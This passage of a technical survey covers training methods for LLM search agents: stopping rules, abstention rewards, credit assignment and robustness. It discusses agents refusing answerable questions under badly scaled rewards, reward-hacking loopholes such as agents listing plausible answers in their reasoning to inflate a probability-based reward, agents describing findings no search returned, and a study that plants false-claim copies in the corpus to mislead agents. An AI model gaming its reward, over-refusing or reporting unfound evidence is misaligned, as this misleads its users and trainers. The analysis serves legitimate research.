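*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) tests whether the evidence is sufficient by listing the claims that an answer requires and comparing each one with every retrieved sentence. For the Scurr question, the claims would be that Scurr was married to a particular person and that this person studied at a particular place. A small model labels each claim-sentence pair as a match, a partial match or no match. The search stops only when every claim has a match, so a passage naming John Dunn would not be enough.

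Roh and Han tested HALT on agents prompted, not trained, to split questions into sub-questions. Each question came with a small set of paragraphs that included the evidence. With claims taken from the datasets' annotations, HALT cut the three-billion-parameter agent's search rounds by 20% to 45% and changed EM by −0.9 to +1.5 points. The seven-billion-parameter agent already stopped by itself on almost every question, and HALT cut its rounds by only 6% to 9%.

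The same check can also detect when an agent stops too early. The larger agent stopped without finding evidence for every claim on 51% of HotpotQA questions, 64% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 79% of MuSiQue questions. Forcing it to continue on the 511 HotpotQA questions where this happened raised EM from 16.2% to 32.3%, but the agent still found evidence for every claim on only 57% of them.

HALT depends on having the right claims. A deployed system has no annotations, so a model must write the claims from the question alone. On the smaller agent, these claims led to lower savings than annotated ones. In a small test on all of Wikipedia, HALT did no harm but saved little, because it stopped the search on only 2.4% of Bamboogle questions.

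### An auditor that can refuse

In *Harness-Search*, a system by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), the agent can propose to end its search but cannot end it on its own. A separate model, the auditor, then tries to write an answer from the evidence the agent has saved. It checks whether the evidence is complete, supports the answer, and fits together. If the evidence fails, the auditor identifies the gap, and the agent's next action must be to change the direction of its search.

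The auditor acts only when the agent proposes to end, so it cannot stop an agent that never does. The harness therefore makes the agent sort its evidence after a set number of searches, then either change direction or propose to end.

With GPT-OSS-20B as the agent's model, the system's final evidence contained 57.8% of the relevant documents on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 29.9% for the best competing harness. The gain on four such benchmarks ranged from 4.6 to 27.9 points. But the system also adds a managed memory and a component that plans new search directions, so these figures do not measure the auditor's separate contribution.

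### Training on the decision itself

Zhang, Dong and colleagues use their replayed attempts to retrain the agent. Their method, DAS, turns each mistake into a pair of continuations from the same point. If the agent searched unnecessarily, the preferred continuation is to answer at once and the rejected one is to search. If it answered wrongly, the preferred continuation is to search again and the rejected one is its original answer.

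The model then learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation, which minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x)) − log(π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x))]).

Here *x* is the history up to the decision, y₊ and y₋ are the preferred and rejected continuations, and π_ref is the agent before this training. σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.3. Training starts with π equal to π_ref, so the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred continuation and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.51. Unlike an outcome reward, this loss applies to a single decision to stop or continue.

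The table shows the effect on the seven-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent on HotpotQA. All figures except the number of searches are percentages.

| Training pairs | EM | Searches | Over-search | Under-search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 2.64 | 30.2 | 54.3 |
| Both kinds | 41.4 | 2.57 | 27.9 | 53.7 |
| Unnecessary searches only | 41.2 | 2.41 | 26.0 | 55.9 |
| Wrong answers only | 40.9 | 2.86 | 33.2 | 46.3 |

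Each kind of pair reduced one error and increased the other, and using both improved all four measures slightly. In the last row, the under-search rate fell by eight points but EM rose by only 0.2. This is puzzling because every wrong answer counts as under-search, so there should have been many more correct answers. The under-search rate must also reflect something else, perhaps a change in how many attempts ended in an answer.

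### Should the policy or the harness decide?

A rule in the harness applies regardless of what the model has learned. This can matter because, in the source-failure experiments, models that recognised useless results still did not follow a written instruction to stop. An outside check also works without retraining the agent, and Roh and Han used the same verifier for both sizes of agent and all three datasets.

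But the rule can only be as accurate as the signal it relies on. Models almost always recognise an unrelated paragraph, but judging whether several passages together answer a question is harder. Luo's judge got this wrong in 27 of its 69 early stops.

Unlike an outside judge, a trained policy needs no second model at run time, and it can learn to search and stop together. The closest comparison of the two approaches uses the seven-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent on HotpotQA. DAS reduced its searches by 2.7% and raised EM by 0.7 points, while Luo's outside judge reduced them by 3.7% and lowered EM by 0.6 points. The two experiments used different copies of Wikipedia, so such small differences do not show which approach is better. Both reductions are far below the 25% that perfect stopping could have achieved. SAAS, the training method with search penalties described earlier, reduced searches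 much more, but it did so partly by skipping first searches, and it lost some accuracy.

An imposed rule is easiest to justify when the harness can reliably check its condition, such as a spent budget or a run of failed searches. An outside check on whether the evidence is sufficient seems safer when it can only make the agent keep searching. If the check does this by mistake, the agent runs extra searches and may retrieve distracting passages, but it can still answer afterwards, whereas it cannot resume searching after a mistaken stop.

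## Can an agent learn to say that it does not know?

An agent that has not found an answer can abstain, but exact match (EM) gives an abstention the same score as a wrong answer, 0, so guessing scores higher on average. Suppose an agent has found that Ruth Scurr's husband was John Dunn, but not where he studied. If "King's College, Cambridge" has a 10% chance of being right, guessing it scores 0.1 on average and abstaining scores 0.

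Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never a model's best response under a binary grader, which gives 1 for a correct response and 0 for anything else. This holds whatever the model believes about the answer. The proof makes no assumption about where the model gets its information, so it also covers an agent whose searches have failed. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

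### When is a guess worth the risk?

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If the agent has a chance *p* of being right, answering earns on average

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−λ) = *p*(1 + λ) − λ.

This is above 0 only if *p* > λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.25, the agent should answer only if its chance of being correct exceeds 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. With λ = 1, the threshold is 0.5. The table shows the average reward for answering.

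| Chance of being right | EM (λ = 0) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.125 | −0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.875 | 0.80 |

*TruthRL* (2025) uses λ = 1. A designer can get the same threshold by giving wrong answers a reward of 0 and abstentions a reward of λ/(1 + λ), as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. A reward of 0.5 for abstaining is therefore equivalent to λ = 1.

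The penalty also changes which searches are worth making. Suppose a search always raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.5 to 0.9. It adds 0.4 to the expected reward under EM, but 0.8 with λ = 1. A search that raises the chance from 0.1 to 0.4 adds 0.3 under EM and nothing with λ = 1, because the agent should abstain with or without the search. A heavy penalty can therefore discourage the first steps of a long search.

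### What training on exact match does to abstention

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (November 2026) measured how often agents abstain when the corpus no longer contains the answer. They deleted the passages that supported the answer and used a prompt that allowed abstaining. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions. After 100 steps of training with Search-R1's method, it abstained on 3% to 14% of them across three runs.

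*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop in abstentions. On 80 multi-hop questions, the untrained model abstained 15 times, while ReSearch, trained from the same model, abstained only three times. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 51.3%, but precision, the share of given answers that were correct, rose only from 50.8% to 53.2%.

Reinforcement learning may not be the only reason search agents answer questions when they should abstain. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving models a search tool raised their accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0% but lowered their abstention accuracy on unanswerable ones by 12.8%.

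*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) reports that Search-R1 abstained on fewer than 1% of unanswerable questions, even when the search tool refused to return an answer. The refusals only made it search more. In 72% of these wrong attempts, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned.

The prompt matters too, because Search-R1's own prompt does not mention abstaining. When Yang and colleagues gave the published agent a prompt that did, it abstained on 36.6% of the questions when the evidence was deleted, but also on 30.2% of the same questions when the evidence was intact. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that an agent can tell when evidence is missing.

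### Why a small penalty can cause mass refusal

Adding a penalty to GRPO may not produce the threshold above. In a group with no correct answer, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels λ, as it cancelled the penalty per search in the earlier example.

Suppose an agent attempts a question four times, abstaining once and answering wrongly three times. The rewards are 0, −λ, −λ and −λ, with a mean of −0.75λ and a standard deviation of 0.433λ. The advantage is 0.75λ/0.433λ = +1.73 for the abstention and −0.25λ/0.433λ = −0.58 for each wrong answer.

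| | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention, mean subtracted | +0.075 | +0.75 |
| Wrong answer, mean subtracted | −0.025 | −0.25 |
| Abstention, also divided by standard deviation | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Wrong answer, also divided by standard deviation | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Yang and colleagues proved that λ cancels in this way for groups of any size that contain only abstentions and wrong answers.

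This distorts training because abstaining in the failed group counts as much as answering correctly in a group with one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers. With λ = 0.1, the correct answer in that second group also gets an advantage of +1.73. Without the division, the advantages would be 0.075 for the abstention and 0.8 for the correct answer.

At λ = 0.1, an agent should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds 9%. But agents trained with the usual division abstained on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. When Yang and colleagues subtracted the mean but did not divide, they could control how often agents abstained by adjusting λ. Raising it from 0 to 0.2 increased abstention on questions with deleted evidence from 31.3% to 44.9%, while accuracy on the unaltered corpus fell from 24.7% to 20.9%.

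The division can also push models towards overconfidence rather than caution, as *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows for models that predict probabilities. In *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, removing the division improved the predicted probabilities without significantly changing accuracy. In all these cases the size of a reward carries information, and the division discards some of it.

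### Deciding when abstention earns a reward

BAPO rewards abstention only when a question seems to be beyond the agent. Liu and colleagues sample eight attempts at each question, and an abstention receives 0.5 if none is correct and 0 otherwise.

This rule can still teach the model to refuse instead of trying to answer. Suppose an attempt that gives an answer has a 20% chance of being right. If the other seven attempts all give answers, the chance that they all fail is 0.8⁷, or 21%. Abstaining then earns an average reward of 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.105, less than the 0.2 for answering. But if the other seven abstain, none of them can be correct, and abstaining earns the full 0.5. The average reward for abstaining therefore rises as the model abstains more often.

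BAPO has two safeguards against this. Early in training, the abstention reward stays off unless the abstention rate falls below 5%. Once the validation score has stopped improving, for instance for five steps in a row, the reward applies to every question except those on which the eight attempts produce at least four different answers, since the model is still exploring them. The table shows the effect on a three-billion-parameter model, in per cent.

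| Reward for abstaining | Abstentions | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.1 | 45.1 |
| 0.5 for every abstention | 53.1 | 30.6 | 62.4 |
| 0.5 if no attempt is correct | 35.2 | 37.8 | 56.0 |
| The same, but off early in training | 20.4 | 43.3 | 52.0 |
| The same, and off when answers vary (BAPO) | 16.8 | 44.8 | 52.8 |

The timing of the abstention reward was a more effective safeguard than its size. Liu and colleagues keep GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so in a group with only wrong answers and abstentions the reward's value of 0.5 cancels out, just as λ does. Lowering the reward would therefore have little effect in such a group, whereas switching it off removes the incentive to abstain.

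With the seven-billion-parameter model, an agent trained without the abstention reward failed all five attempts at 76.7% of the questions that BAPO's agent refused. It answered the rest correctly at least once, so BAPO's agent refused some questions that the model could answer.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, first tried a fixed reward for abstaining. A reward of just 0.05 led a model trained from scratch to refuse 99.9% of questions, probably in part because of the same cancellation. A model that had first imitated 5,000 successful searches refused only 44.1%, even with a reward of 0.8.

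Their own method, AWA-RL, gives the agent a base reward of 1 − *p*^γ for abstaining on a question, where *p* is the success rate of an earlier version of the agent on that question. The "courage" factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and lower values discourage abstaining. With γ = 0.2, the best setting, the base reward is 0.45 for a question with a 5% success rate and 0.04 for one with an 80% rate. The reward also falls when the agent abstains more often than expected and rises when it abstains less often.

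This has a drawback when a search on an easy question happens to fail. The agent has found no evidence, but it still earns more reward on average by guessing than by abstaining if its guess has more than about a 4% chance of being right. *TIAR* (2026) has a similar weakness because its abstention reward is 1 − 2*p*. On a question that the model usually gets right, *TIAR* penalizes abstaining nearly as much as a wrong answer.

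Zhang and colleagues report that AWA-RL's agent abstained on 19.2% of questions. When Yang and colleagues tested the published version, it abstained on at most about 1% of ordinary questions, and on none of the questions in one test set with deleted evidence. In 60% of those attempts, the agent instead requested a fifth search, although the limit was four. Doubling the limit barely raised the abstention rate. The learned behaviour may depend on details of the harness.

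An abstention could also tell the user what information is missing. On questions known to be unanswerable, *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know" and a further 0.7 if the model correctly explains what is missing.

### When copies of a false claim hide the evidence

An agent can also be wrong because the passages it reads agree on a false answer. For each of 1,114 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, Yang and colleagues wrote a short, unsupported claim that gave a false answer. They added up to eight paraphrased copies of the claim to Wikipedia, leaving the original evidence in place. With eight copies, all twelve agents tested, five untrained and seven trained by reinforcement learning, switched to the false answer on 58% to 73% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model switched on 63%, slightly more than the seven-billion-parameter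 one.

The false copies misled agents mainly by keeping them from retrieving the original evidence. Each search returned only three passages, so copies could fill all three places, and agents tended to stop searching once a passage stated an answer. Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches per question on the clean corpus and 1.91 with eight false copies. For three agents studied more closely, the share of attempts that retrieved the original evidence fell from 53–72% with one copy to 20–31% with eight. These agents switched to the false answer in 25–34% of cases when they retrieved the evidence and in 70–85% when they did not. Some of that gap may arise because the evidence is easier to find for easier questions.

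Searching for longer only partly solves the problem. Search-R1 still switched on 55.5% of questions when the harness forced it to make at least three searches. One question asked who wrote the song performed by the performer of "The Story". After reading copies that named Tim Hanseroth, Search-R1 searched for "Tim Hanseroth", found that he was a songwriter for the singer Brandi Carlile, and gave his name. The correct answer was Phil Hanseroth, and searching for Tim could only make the false answer look more plausible.

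### Training an agent to look for the original source

Yang and colleagues' training method, EchoSpec, uses altered copies of the corpus. Some copies contain paraphrases of the real evidence, of a false claim or of a true claim. In others, the evidence gives a different answer or is missing. The true and false claims are worded identically except for the answer, so the agent cannot tell them apart by style and has to check the source.

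In the first stage, a 32-billion-parameter model answers the questions with a hint that names the supporting articles. Yang and colleagues keep 3,582 good attempts, remove the hints, and fine-tune the smaller model on them. Untrained models rarely search past the copies, so this stage teaches the smaller model some of that behavior for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

The second stage is reinforcement learning without the division by the standard deviation. The rewards are:

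- 1 for a correct answer after retrieving the evidence, or for abstaining when the evidence is missing
- 0.25 for a correct answer without the evidence
- 0 for abstaining when the question is answerable
- −0.1 for a wrong answer

On an answerable question, the threshold for answering is 0.1/1.1, or 9%, if the agent has retrieved the evidence and 0.1/0.35, or 29%, if it has not. The agent also earns a bonus for retrieving the evidence and the pages that lead to it. This bonus is the same whether the agent then answers or abstains, so it doesn't change either threshold.

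The table compares versions of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, in per cent. The last row covers the usual seven datasets.

| | Untrained | EM reward | Second stage only | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the false answer (eight copies) | 58.8 | 67.7 | 69.4 | 47.2 | 28.9 |
| Retrieved the evidence (eight copies) | 7.1 | 15.9 | 9.4 | 21.0 | 25.8 |
| Abstained when evidence was missing | 49.2 | 1.4 | 32.5 | 33.1 | 37.6 |
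| Precision | 41.1 | 37.2 | 42.4 | 47.0 | 47.1 |

The second stage alone preserved abstention but did not protect against false copies. A penalty helps only when the agent accurately estimates its chances of being right, and several agreeing passages can make a false answer look certain. On ordinary questions, the first stage accounts for nearly all the gain in precision.

After training, the agent still has trouble recognising missing evidence. It abstained on 37.6% of questions when the evidence was missing and on 27.8% when it was intact, a gap of about ten points. Untrained models had gaps of five to ten points. The method worked better with Llama-3.1-8B, which abstained on 52.5% of questions when the evidence was missing and 25.0% when it was intact, a gap of 27.5 points. Abstaining when the evidence is intact can be the right choice if the agent's searches have not found it.

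### How many correct answers does abstaining cost?

An agent that abstains loses some answers it would have got right. The table shows the published results for three seven-billion-parameter agents, converted to answers per hundred questions. Abstaining is worthwhile when the penalty for a wrong answer, relative to the value of a correct one, is greater than the figure in the last column.

| Agent | Compared with | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Break-even cost |
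|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAPO | Same training, no abstention reward | 1.1 | 12 | 0.09 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | Same training, no abstention reward | 2.3 | 16 | 0.15 |
| EchoSpec | Search-R1 | 3.5 | 22 | 0.16 |

By these figures, abstaining is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is at least a sixth of the benefit from a correct one. The datasets and scoring differ between rows, and EchoSpec's training differs from Search-R1's in more than the reward, so the rows are not a ranking.

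The net loss is also smaller than the number of correct answers lost by abstaining. EchoSpec's agent abstained on about 26% of questions, and Search-R1 answered 22% of those correctly. Abstaining therefore lost between five and six correct answers per hundred questions, but the agent made up for about two of them by answering the other questions better.

The right threshold depends on the use, since a wrong answer about a drug dose does more harm than one about a film. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt so that a model can adjust its threshold. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, four leading models from late 2025 abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four still guessed so often that they scored below the zero they would have got by abstaining on every question. BAPO, AWA-RL and EchoSpec do not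 train agents to respond to a stated penalty, so a user who needs a stricter threshold would have to retrain them or add an outside check.

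## Which step of a search deserves the credit?

An outcome reward doesn't distinguish the searches that found the evidence from those that wasted a turn. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. In attempt 5 of the worked Scurr example, the good query "John Dunn education" got an advantage of −0.5 only because the agent then shortened its answer to "King's College". Useless searches also get credit when the final answer is correct. If attempt 1 had sent the same query twice before answering correctly, the repeat would have received the same +2 advantage as the query that found the page.

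Such errors partly average out over many attempts, but they are common. In *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a three-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent at several points in its training. They found that 38% to 51% of the tokens in searches up to the first result containing the reference answer came from attempts that then answered wrongly. They also found that 33% to 40% of the tokens with a positive advantage came from searches after that result or from attempts that never found such a result.

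An outcome reward also provides no training signal on a question that every attempt gets wrong. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a training run in which 3,285 of 8,192 groups of attempts at the same question failed entirely, although some of the failed attempts had found much better evidence than others.

A process reward could help in both situations, provided that a program can work out what each step was worth.

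### The rise in the answer's probability

*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO) uses the model itself to value each turn. The program appends the reference answer to the attempt so far and calculates how probable the model finds it. For a history *h* and a reference answer y\* with *L* tokens, the score and the reward for turn *t* are

*S*(h) = (1/*L*) log π(y\* | h),

rₜ = *S*(hₜ) − *S*(hₜ₋₁).

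Suppose the model gives the tokens of "King's College, Cambridge" a geometric mean probability of 0.05 before any search, 0.08 after reading that Scurr married John Dunn, and 0.80 after reading Dunn's page. The first search earns a reward of ln(0.08/0.05) = 0.47, and the second earns ln(0.80/0.08) = 2.30. Both searches keep these rewards even if the agent then answers "King's College". The first search earns little even though it made the second possible, so IGPO also passes part of each later reward back to earlier turns.

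*TIPS* (Xie, 2026) applies the same idea to PPO and reports that it raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average EM by a relative 11.8%, or about four points.

Dou (2026), in *CIGPO*, calculates the probabilities with a model that is frozen during training, so the measure does not drift as the agent learns. The agent in this experiment picks documents from a small fixed set instead of writing queries. With a three-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, CIGPO raised F1 from 25.2 to 51.8. The GRPO baseline reached 43.0 at step 50 and then collapsed. CIGPO was at 42.9 at that step, so its lead over GRPO came from avoiding the collapse, not from learning faster. Each group contained only two attempts, which makes identical scores, and therefore zero advantages, unusually likely. CIGPO's EM also fell from 24.2 to 15.0 between steps 100 and 200, even as its F1 rose.

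### Scoring the documents alone

IGPO's measure can rise even when a search finds no evidence. If the agent writes "He may have studied at King's College, Cambridge" before a useless search, the reference answer becomes more probable because its words are already in the context. A rise in the average probability from 0.05 to 0.40 would give a reward of ln 8 = 2.08, nearly as much as finding Dunn's page. An agent could raise its reward this way by listing plausible answers in its reasoning.

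Wang and colleagues' Evidence-based Credit Assignment (ECA) closes this loophole. It scores the reference answer from a separate prompt that holds only the question and the documents found so far, each listed once. Rewording a thought or a query can therefore change the score only if it brings in a new document. Wang and colleagues did not test a version that keeps the agent's text in the prompt, so we don't know how large the problem is in practice.

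ECA also credits a search with whatever follows from it. If Φ(Dₖ) is the score after *k* searches and *H* is the maximum number of searches, search *k* receives

Uₖ = [Φ(D_H) − Φ(Dₖ₋₁)] / (*cH*),

with *H* = 3 and a scaling constant *c* = 2. In Wang and colleagues' example, Φ starts at −8 and the three searches move it to −4, −7 and −7. The first search gets (−7 + 8)/6 = 1/6, because the agent ended with better evidence than it started with. The second brought in distracting passages and gets −1/2, and the third gets 0. With the probabilities assumed above for the Scurr question, the two searches would get 0.46 and 0.38, so the search that found the husband's name no longer looks unimportant.

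The program then compares each value with those of other attempts at the same question and cancels any positive credit for a search that returned no new document. The result changes a search's advantage by at most 0.2. The final answer's advantage still depends only on the outcome reward.

ECA raised average EM over the usual seven datasets from 37.2 to 38.2 with Qwen2.5-3B and from 37.8 to 42.6 with the 7B model. It also limited repetition in the smaller model. The share of attempts containing a repeated query was 24% before training, and it rose to 42% with the outcome reward alone but only to 25% with ECA. In one test, the agents had to locate the country with the code ISO 3166-2:CV. The agent trained on the outcome reward sent the same query three times and answered "Cabo Verde". The ECA agent searched for "Cabo Verde location" and found that the country lies in the central Atlantic.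 ECA did not teach the agents when to stop, since they used all three searches on almost every question.

The choice of which text receives the credit, though a small design decision, changed the score by more than the one-point gain at 3B. A close variant of ECA scored 38.1 when the credit covered the query and the reasoning before it, 36.4 when it was spread over the entire attempt, and 35.3, below plain GRPO, when it covered only the query.

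Documents can also distort the measure. A page may mention King's College for an unrelated reason, and a page that names Scurr's husband may not make his college any more likely.

### Removing a turn afterwards

Some evidence becomes useful only in combination with what the agent finds later. Zhu, Wu and Wang (2026), in *LOTAPO*, therefore wait until the attempt is complete. They replace one search and its results with a placeholder and measure how much the reference answer's score drops:

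Δₜ = *S*(all turns) − *S*(all turns except *t*).

Suppose that removing the first Scurr search lowers the average probability from 0.80 to 0.40, because nothing else connects John Dunn with Ruth Scurr. Removing the second search instead lowers it to 0.08. The first search then gets a credit of ln(0.80/0.40) = 0.69 and the second gets ln(0.80/0.08) = 2.30, so the first gets more credit than it did under IGPO's immediate reward.

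The method handles duplicate results poorly. If two searches both returned Dunn's page, removing either one would change little, so neither would get much credit. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model such interactions. Their measure also removes the agent's reasoning along with the documents, so a turn can still earn credit for naming the answer in its reasoning.

LOTAPO compares each turn with the others in its group, so a turn's step-level advantage can have the opposite sign from its measured effect on the score. If the average turn lowers the score by 0.5, a turn that lowers it by 0.1 gets a positive advantage. LOTAPO sets the advantage to zero whenever the two signs conflict. Most of the gain over IGPO came from adding this filter to turn removal. With a three-billion-parameter model, average EM was 27.3 for IGPO, 28.2 for IGPO with the filter, 28.5 for turn removal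 without the filter, and 32.6 for the full method.

### Comparing attempts that share a state

A program can also value a step by comparing what followed it with what happened in other attempts that reached a similar point, without calculating how probable the reference answer is. GiGPO finds points where different attempts at a question reached the same or nearly the same state. It compares the final rewards that followed, discounted by the number of steps remaining, and adds the resulting advantage to the usual advantage for the whole attempt.

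Attempts 1 and 5 in the worked group had both just read Dunn's page. Attempt 1 gave the full answer and scored 1, while attempt 5 shortened it and scored 0, so their answers get an extra +1 and −1. Both had earlier used the query "John Dunn education". Four attempts reached the state after the first search, and only attempt 1 succeeded, so the query still gets −0.58 in attempt 5. GiGPO therefore penalizes the query, though less than the shortened answer. The method also depends on attempts happening to reach the same state, because they always share a starting point but may soon diverge.

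The discount favours short attempts. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-8B, the GiGPO agent searched 1.62 times per question, compared with 1.72 for an agent trained on outcomes and 2.99 for IGPO. It did write better queries than the untrained model. Given the same search histories, its next query found 49.6% of the supporting documents, compared with 40.0% for the untrained model. But its EM was 47.2, compared with 49.5 for the agent trained on outcomes. Zhao and colleagues' analysis suggests that it scored lower because GiGPO discourages further searching.

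Tree-based methods create shared states on purpose by continuing one attempt in several ways. Tree-GRPO compares the branches with each other, and *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) gives more branches to states where the evidence has made the reference answer more probable. *SIGHT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score to steer the agent during training. After a high score, the program copies the attempt and adds a hint that the agent has found critical information. After a low score, it adds a hint to consider what is still missing. The training update excludes the hints so that the agent learns to act well without them.

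SIGHT also has the agent summarise each result and adds 0.2 to the reward if the reference answer appears anywhere in the summaries. Because the agent writes the summaries, it could earn the bonus by adding an answer from memory or listing several candidates.

Shen and colleagues first measured how much individual choices affect the final reward. They took 294 states from 70 questions, sampled different actions at each state, and finished every attempt with the model's most likely actions. At more than half of the states, the choice of action had almost no effect on the reward. At about 10% of them, the reward's standard deviation across the sampled actions was above 0.4. Choices about what to search for or which page to open mattered more than choices about how to summarise or answer.

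Their method, CARL, creates more branches where the model is uncertain, as a cheap substitute for this measurement. The advantage of an action is the rise in the expected reward,

*A* = E[*R* | after the action] − E[*R* | before the action].

Suppose the agent has found John Dunn's name and the program samples three next actions. The query "John Dunn education" leads to one correct answer and one shortened answer, so its expected reward is 0.5. The vaguer query "John Dunn" and an immediate guess both lead to 0. The average across the three actions is 0.17, so the first query gets +0.33 and the other two actions get −0.17 each. Of the two answers that follow the first query, the correct one gets +0.5 and the shortened one gets −0.5, so the shortened answer is penalized without penalizing the query that led to it.

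CARL leaves out of the update any action it sampled only once. With a four-billion-parameter reasoning model, it raised average F1 from 57.0 to 58.4 and updated the model on 32 actions per question instead of 81. When Shen and colleagues kept the branching but used the outcome reward, F1 fell to 52.9. Because CARL relies on uncertainty to decide where to branch, it creates few branches where the model is confidently wrong and may never try the alternative.

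### Separate credit for finding and using evidence

Grounded Credit Assignment (GCA), by Liu and colleagues, divides an attempt by function. It checks whether any search result contained the reference answer and, separately, whether the final answer was correct. With GRPO, the advantages of the attempts that found the answer text add up to

*n* *p*(1 − *p*)Δ / σ,

where *n* is the group size, *p* is the share of attempts that found the text, Δ is how much more accurate those attempts were than the rest, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores.

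In the worked group, attempts 1 and 5 found the text, and one of them answered correctly. None of the other three did, so Δ = 0.5 and the sum is 5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5/0.4 = +1.5. If attempt 2 had guessed correctly from memory, Δ would be 1/2 − 1/3 and the sum would fall to +0.41. If two of those three attempts had guessed correctly, the sum would be −0.41, and training would discourage the attempts that found the evidence.

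This may explain why, as Search-R1's training raised accuracy on Bamboogle, the share of correct answers with supporting text in the search results fell from 84.0% to 42.9%.

GCA adjusts the advantages as follows:

- If the agent found the answer text but answered wrongly, the searches up to that point get a smaller penalty and the answer gets a larger one.
- If the agent found the text and answered correctly, those searches and the answer get more credit, while later searches get slightly less.
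- If the agent answered correctly without finding text that the corpus contains, the whole attempt gets slightly less credit.
- If the agent answered correctly although the corpus does not contain the answer, the update skips that attempt's own tokens, but its score still affects the advantages of the other attempts.

No adjustment exceeds 10% of a token's advantage. In attempt 5, the searches' advantage would move from −0.5 to −0.475 at most, and the answer's to −0.55.

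The reported gains are large for such small changes. Average EM rose from 37.4 to 43.1 with Qwen2.5-3B, and from 46.3 to 52.6 with a 30-billion-parameter model. With the smaller model, the share of attempts that found the answer text rose from 45.8% to 64.7%. Liu and colleagues explain that the adjustment always favours searches that find evidence, so it doesn't cancel out across attempts as the outcome reward does. But the results depend on the size of the adjustments, and making them 50% larger lowered the smaller model's EM to 36.9, below the baseline. Liu and colleagues did not test every adjustment separately. Some of the gain may come from leaving out correct answers that the corpus cannot support, since Zhao and colleagues found that questions with such answers distort training.

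DeSA first trains the agent to search, then trains it to answer. This requires choosing when to switch, and the agent no longer learns the two skills together. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) instead redistributes an attempt's advantage according to how much each search contributed. It does this only for successful attempts, because it is harder to tell which search caused a failure.

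### Which comparisons share a test bed?

The table summarises the four methods with the most useful tests. Scores are averages over the usual seven datasets, in EM except for CARL, which uses F1.

| Method and model | Training questions | Outcome reward | With step credit | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECA, Qwen2.5-3B | 8,192 from two datasets | 37.2 | 38.2 | Scores the answer for each new set of documents |
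| ECA, Qwen2.5-7B | The same | 37.8 | 42.6 | The same |
| GCA, Qwen2.5-3B | About 170,000 from the same two datasets | 37.4 | 43.1 | Matches strings and checks whether the corpus contains the answer |
| GCA, Qwen3-30B-A3B | The same | 46.3 | 52.6 | The same |
| LOTAPO, Qwen2.5-3B | 80,000 from four datasets | 26.3 | 32.6 | Scores the answer once per search and once for the whole attempt |
| CARL, 4B reasoning model | As for ASearcher, an earlier agent | 57.0 | 58.4 | Samples about as many actions, with 60% fewer in the update |

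Each row compares two agents from the same experiment, but scores can't be compared across rows. The outcome-reward baselines for Qwen2.5-3B range from 26.3 to 37.4, and LOTAPO's final score is lower than the scores the other two groups reached without step credit. GiGPO's scores also vary between groups. Liu and colleagues list an average of 42.1 for a 3B version, including 64.1 on Bamboogle, whereas Wang and colleagues' own run averaged 37.0 and scored 27.2 on Bamboogle.

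Wang and colleagues ran GRPO, GiGPO and ECA under the same conditions. Zhu and colleagues did the same for Search-R1, IGPO, LOTAPO and StepSearch, which rewards searches for covering labelled documents and penalises repetition. Shen and colleagues compared CARL with GRPO and three tree-based methods. In Liu and colleagues' study, only the untrained model and Search-R1 were definitely tested under the same conditions as GCA. None of these experiments compares ECA, LOTAPO, CARL and GCA with each other.

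Zhao and colleagues made the only comparison here whose authors were not promoting their own method. The table gives average EM over five datasets.

| Model and search format | Outcome reward | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, function calls | 49.5 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruction-tuned, function calls | 45.2 | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, tags | 42.4 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 44.9 |
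| Qwen2.5-7B instruction-tuned, tags | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, tags | 45.5 | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |

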